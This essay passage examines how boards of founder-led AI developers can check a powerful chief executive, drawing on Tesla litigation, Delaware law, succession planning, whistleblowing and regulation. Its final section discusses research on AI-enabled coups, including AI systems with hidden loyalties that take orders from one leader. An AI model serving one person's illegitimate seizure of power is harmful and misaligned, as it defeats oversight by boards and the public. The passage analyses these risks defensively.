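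McCormick canceled the whole plan. Shareholders voted for it again in June 2024, after Tesla had sent them a copy of the ruling, but she refused to change her decision. On December 19, 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court restored the plan in *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025). A court can cancel a deal this way only if it can put everyone back where they started, and nobody could give Musk back six years of work. The shareholder who sued had sought no other remedy, so he received $1 in damages, according to Fenwick's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Rescission*.

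The Delaware Supreme Court did not decide whether Musk had controlled the decision. It said its justices had "varying views" on whether he and the directors were liable, and it ruled on a narrower ground on which they agreed. It therefore neither approved nor rejected the trial court's reasoning about superstar status. By then, the legislature had changed the rule for most other cases.

### Delaware's one-third minimum

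Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), which Delaware enacted on March 25, 2025, defines a controlling shareholder in section 144 of the Delaware Code. People qualify if they have a majority of the votes or the right to choose a majority of the directors. Anyone else must have at least one-third of the votes, authority to manage the business, and power equivalent to a majority shareholder's. Musk had 21.9% of Tesla's votes, so he would not have qualified, however much the company depended on him.

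SB 21 also made it easier to protect deals with real controllers from lawsuits. Before, companies generally needed approval from both an independent committee and the disinterested shareholders to avoid a fairness review. Now either approval is enough for most deals, but a controller who wants to buy out the other shareholders still needs both.

A shareholder challenged the law in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*, arguing that the legislature had taken away powers the state constitution gives the Court of Chancery. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on February 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026). It reasoned that the Court of Chancery would still hear these claims, but under a different standard. The justices also let the law cover earlier deals, except those already in court by February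 17, 2025.

There is a reasonable case for the new definition. Pollman and Will's *The Lost History of Transaction-Specific Control* (2025) traces the idea that a shareholder can control a single deal to brief remarks in rulings from the early 2000s. Those rulings cited an older case, *Kahn v. Lynch*, which had not said this. Pollman and Will, the latter a Court of Chancery judge, also object that the reasoning can be circular, because a court looks at how a shareholder behaved during a deal to decide how strictly to examine that behavior. Investors with small stakes cannot easily tell beforehand whether they owe duties to the other shareholders.

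A fixed one-third minimum overlooks influence below that level. A January 2026 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog notes that the US Supreme Court refused in the 1930s to rule out control below one-third, and considered managerial roles and financial dependence as well as shares. Another section of Delaware's corporate law presumes control at 20%. Some law professors argue that the older, broader test survives alongside the statute. *SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) calls this claim "jaw-dropping". The statute's text favors the critic, because under it no person "shall be deemed a controlling stockholder" without meeting the new criteria.

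At the AI developers with mission guardians, the definition seems to cover the guardians more easily than the chief executives. The OpenAI Foundation chooses all of OpenAI's directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven, so both appear to qualify. Altman's importance to the staff, however great, would not qualify him. Anthropic's founders are harder to classify because they hold 50.1% of the general vote but elect only a minority of the board.

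The older test would not have helped a board dismiss its chief executive either, because these rules govern deals between a company and the person who controls it. A court can cancel an unfair pay plan, but *Tornetta* did not make it easier for Tesla's directors to replace Musk.

### What shareholders will tolerate

Hamdani and Kastiel argue that more independent directors and more powerful shareholders may not restrain a superstar chief executive, because directors and shareholders also want him to stay. At Netflix's 2013 annual meeting, 73% of shareholders voted to separate the jobs of chair and chief executive, both of which Reed Hastings held. Netflix ignored the nonbinding vote. Between 2013 and 2020, shareholders gave majority support to 25 governance proposals, yet they kept reelecting Hastings. The company agreed to substantial changes only in early 2022, after its share price had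 fallen sharply.

Similarly, a majority of shareholders at the software company Oracle voted against the pay of its founder, Larry Ellison, six years in a row, but reelected him to the board by wide margins at the same meetings.

Hamdani and Kastiel argue that a superstar chief executive's power fades when investors stop believing in him, and that he cannot take more from the company than investors think his special contribution is worth. They therefore doubt that courts should treat superstars as controlling shareholders. The benefit would be limited, and judges would need a way to tell a superstar from a chief executive who is merely good. Judges might also have to put a value on a particular person's vision.

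The second limit is weaker when staff would leave with the chief executive, because the threat of a walkout can protect much more misconduct than his talent alone would. Suppose a company is worth 100 under its founder and 90 under a successor if everyone stays, but only 50 if the researchers leave with the founder. The founder himself contributes 10, but shareholders who expect a walkout would rather let him take 40 than dismiss him.

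Hamdani and Kastiel see some value in giving shareholders a separate vote on each deal between the company and its chief executive. Shareholders could then reject a deal without removing the chief executive. Hamdani and Kastiel admit that this may not work, since Tesla's shareholders approved the 2018 pay plan by a wide margin.

Tesla's next big pay vote shows the difficulty. In October 2025 its chair, Robyn Denholm, warned shareholders in a letter that Musk might resign if they rejected a new award, and that Tesla could lose significant value without him. In November they approved the award, which could be worth up to $1 trillion, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinstates Elon Musk's 2018 Tesla Incentive Package*. By then Tesla had reincorporated in Texas, so Delaware's rules no longer governed its new pay decisions.

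Tesla's board told the public that the company could not risk losing Musk, so if the directors later want to dismiss him, he can quote their own letter to shareholders. Denholm may still have been right, and shareholders had good reason to want to know what the directors thought. Musk will also receive the full award only if Tesla becomes far more valuable.

Outsiders cannot rely on investors for protection either. Hamdani and Kastiel think shareholders will often tolerate misconduct that harms other people, as long as it does not reduce the company's value much. They think the *Caremark* doctrine, under which directors can be personally liable for failing to oversee a company's compliance with the law, could help here. Directors who face this liability have a reason to act even when shareholders would rather they did not. However, the doctrine would do little about serious risks that an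 AI developer can take without breaking any law.

### A successor and a plan for the first week

A board depends less on its chief executive's skill and contacts if someone else is ready to take over. The New York Stock Exchange requires most listed companies to adopt governance guidelines that cover succession, including emergency succession. The requirement is weak because a company can meet it with a few general sentences, and it does not apply to private AI developers.

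To be useful, a founder-led AI company's succession plan would have to name a successor who has agreed to defend the chief executive's removal publicly, and include a statement of reasons that the directors' lawyers have already checked. It would also have to specify who would call the main investors and suppliers, and who could cut off the chief executive's access to the company's money and computer systems. OpenAI's board had arranged little of this in 2023.

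Preparing for a dismissal could change the board's decision. In the earlier example, dismissal had a 40% chance of leading to an upheaval. It would be worthwhile if a respected successor reduced that chance to 15%.

Naming a deputy as successor may create a rival to the chief executive and lead other ambitious managers to leave. If the board lets the chief executive choose the deputy, it may get somebody who would resign if the chief executive were removed, as Greg Brockman did at OpenAI. Tesla's 2025 award to Elon Musk creates a milder version of this problem because it requires him to help develop a framework for his own succession, though only to earn the last two of its twelve installments.

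The directors can reduce these risks by preparing several people and talking to them regularly without the chief executive present. Part-time directors of a fast-growing company may not have time for this, and a chief executive who feels threatened can make it unpleasant.

### Information from people other than the chief executive

Directors who learn about the company only from its chief executive can't easily judge whether to dismiss him. In *AGI Labs Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposed that developers employ a permanent team to check how well they manage risk and report directly to the board, independently of senior managers. The team could also receive complaints from whistleblowers.

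Many large companies already have internal auditors. Schuett concedes that they cost money, slow work down and depend on the quality of the people who do the job, and that there is little empirical evidence for the benefits he describes. An audit team also depends on managers for access to documents and systems. To keep the team independent, the board would have to control its budget, hiring and dismissals. Otherwise the chief executive could cut its funding or promote its best people into other jobs.

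The directors could also hire outside lawyers and technical advisers. Such advisers would have been particularly useful to OpenAI's old board, whose case against Altman rested largely on screenshots from one executive. An adviser could have interviewed the people named in Sutskever's memo, though this would have increased the risk that Altman would hear about the inquiry. If a board ordered such reviews routinely, a review prompted by a real suspicion would attract less attention.

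Employees can also tell directors things that managers leave out. In a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns about risk with the board, regulators and an independent organization, and to promise not to retaliate.

Employees' reports to directors are hard to keep anonymous when only a few people know about a problem. A reporting channel can also fill up with personal grievances, and directors without technical staff may be unable to tell which complaints matter. Employees will not use the channel if they think the company will find another reason to dismiss them. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni could discourage colleagues from reporting problems, even if the company's reasons were sound.

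Better information makes a dismissal easier to justify and may persuade some staff to stay, but it does not prevent a supplier or competitor from offering them jobs.

### Contracts and shares that outlast the founder

The obvious response to pressure from investors and suppliers is to write contracts that continue unchanged under a new chief executive. A developer could refuse any clause that lets an investor withhold money because a named person has left. It could also ask computing suppliers for long notice periods and buy from more than one.

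These terms would reduce the company's dependence on relationships that the founder manages personally. Investors backing the founder would want something in return, such as a lower share price. Buying from several suppliers also means giving up discounts and adapting software to different chips. A small developer may have too little bargaining power to get such terms.

Even a perfect supply contract would not have stopped Microsoft from offering jobs to OpenAI's staff. OpenAI could have asked Microsoft to promise not to recruit them, but such agreements restrict what employees can earn and can violate competition law. A narrow, temporary promise tied to a genuine partnership would be easier to defend than a general one, but it would not bind Google, Salesforce or anyone else outside the partnership.

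The coordination model described earlier suggests changing employees' incentives. A company could let staff sell shares at fixed times each year, so that dismissing the chief executive would be less likely to threaten one very large sale. It could also promise in advance to pay a bonus to everyone who stays for a year after a change of chief executive. The bonus would have to be large enough to influence employees' decisions, which would make it expensive. Paying $1 million each to 770 people would cost $770 million, although $1 million per person is a small fraction of the roughly $32 million per person that Microsoft was prepared to spend.

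The bonus need not match a competitor's offer if most people would prefer to stay, because its main purpose is to convince them that their colleagues will stay too. If the senior researchers have already resigned, a bonus of this size probably comes too late. It could also give staff a financial reason to welcome a dismissal, although the board could limit this incentive by keeping the bonus small compared with their existing shares.

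Punishing employees who leave is a cheaper but more dangerous way to discourage a mass exit. In May 2024 Vox reported that under OpenAI's exit documents, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticize the company. Altman apologized, and OpenAI dropped the terms. A rule that discourages a mass exit can also keep people quiet about a danger. Employees also need to be able to leave a company they think is behaving badly, including when its board is wrong.

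### Enforcement from outside

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley concluded from their experience on OpenAI's board that reforms within companies would not be enough. In a May 2024 *Economist* article, *AI firms mustn't govern themselves*, they argued that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit and called on governments to start building effective regulation immediately. They also warned that badly designed rules could burden small companies and protect the biggest ones from competition.

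Toner and McCauley have an interest in this conclusion, since it makes their defeat look more like the system's fault than the result of their own planning. Their argument still holds even if they handled the dismissal badly. A better-prepared board might have won in 2023, but the public would still have been relying on four people to make no serious mistakes.

With outside enforcement, less depends on dismissing the chief executive. If a regulator can demand information or stop a dangerous release, the directors do not have to choose between tolerating the danger and risking the company. Staff cannot make the regulator back down by threatening to move to a competitor bound by the same rules. The conditions that attorneys general attached to OpenAI's restructuring provide a little of this enforcement, but only for one developer.

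Critics usually reply, with some justification, that regulators are slower than companies and know less about the technology. Delaware's review of OpenAI's restructuring took about a year, whereas the company's November 2023 crisis was over in five days. An official who learns about a model from the company's own reports has the same problem as a badly informed director. Governments can hire experts and require outside testing, but developers can usually pay those experts more.

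Speed matters less for rules that apply before a crisis. For instance, a regulator that requires a company to report safety incidents does not have to act within days of a dismissal. Regulators' lack of information is the more serious objection, because they can't ask about a problem that nobody outside the company has heard of. Internal auditors and protected whistleblowers would therefore help regulators as well as directors.

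A regulator may also be reluctant to remove a founder. In 2018 the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Musk of fraud over a social media post about Tesla. He settled for $20 million and stepped down as chairman but remained chief executive. Hamdani and Kastiel suggest that Tesla's dependence on him may explain why the commission did not demand more.

The settlement proved hard to enforce through the board. Musk had to get a lawyer's approval for certain posts, but McCormick found that Musk decided for himself which posts needed it. If Musk thought he had waited long enough for the lawyer's reply, he posted anyway. Denholm, who replaced Musk as chair, had at first declined the job but reconsidered when he asked her.

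American bank regulators can remove a bank's officers for serious misconduct. If regulators had a similar power over AI developers, directors would not have to act alone. But governments have their own interests, and officials could use this power against a chief executive who refused a government request for good reasons, as Dario Amodei did with the Defense Department. Requiring a court hearing and allowing removal only on a short list of grounds would reduce this risk but make removal slower.

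### If AI systems do the research

Most of these proposals assume that an AI developer cannot work without its researchers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) questions how long that will be true. It points out that anyone trying to seize power has always needed the cooperation of many other people, some of whom may refuse. Advanced AI could do their work instead. At an AI company, a leader who needed few human researchers would have less to fear if they objected, resigned or told outsiders what was happening.

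If AI systems could continue the research after a walkout, staff would have less power to protect a leader, because the directors could dismiss a popular founder and lose much less. Microsoft's offer in November 2023 to hire OpenAI's staff would also have been less of a threat if OpenAI could have replaced most of the departing team with AI systems.

A walkout can badly damage a developer that still needs its researchers, so its directors have to plan for one. But plans based on how staff behaved in 2023 could fail once AI systems do most of the work, and it is hard to predict how soon that might happen.

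It is uncertain whether AI would give more power to the board or to the chief executive. A board has the legal right to decide who may use the company's systems, but in practice a few managers and engineers control the passwords. If the AI systems took instructions only from the chief executive, the directors might be unable to run the company after dismissing him. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers make their systems refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power, test the systems for hidden loyalties, and avoid giving a few people exclusive access to the most powerful ones.

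Directors would have to arrange this before a dispute, with help from engineers who do not answer only to the chief executive. Directors would also need enough computing power to keep the systems running. A developer that replaced its researchers with AI would depend less on its staff and more on the companies that supply its chips and data centers.
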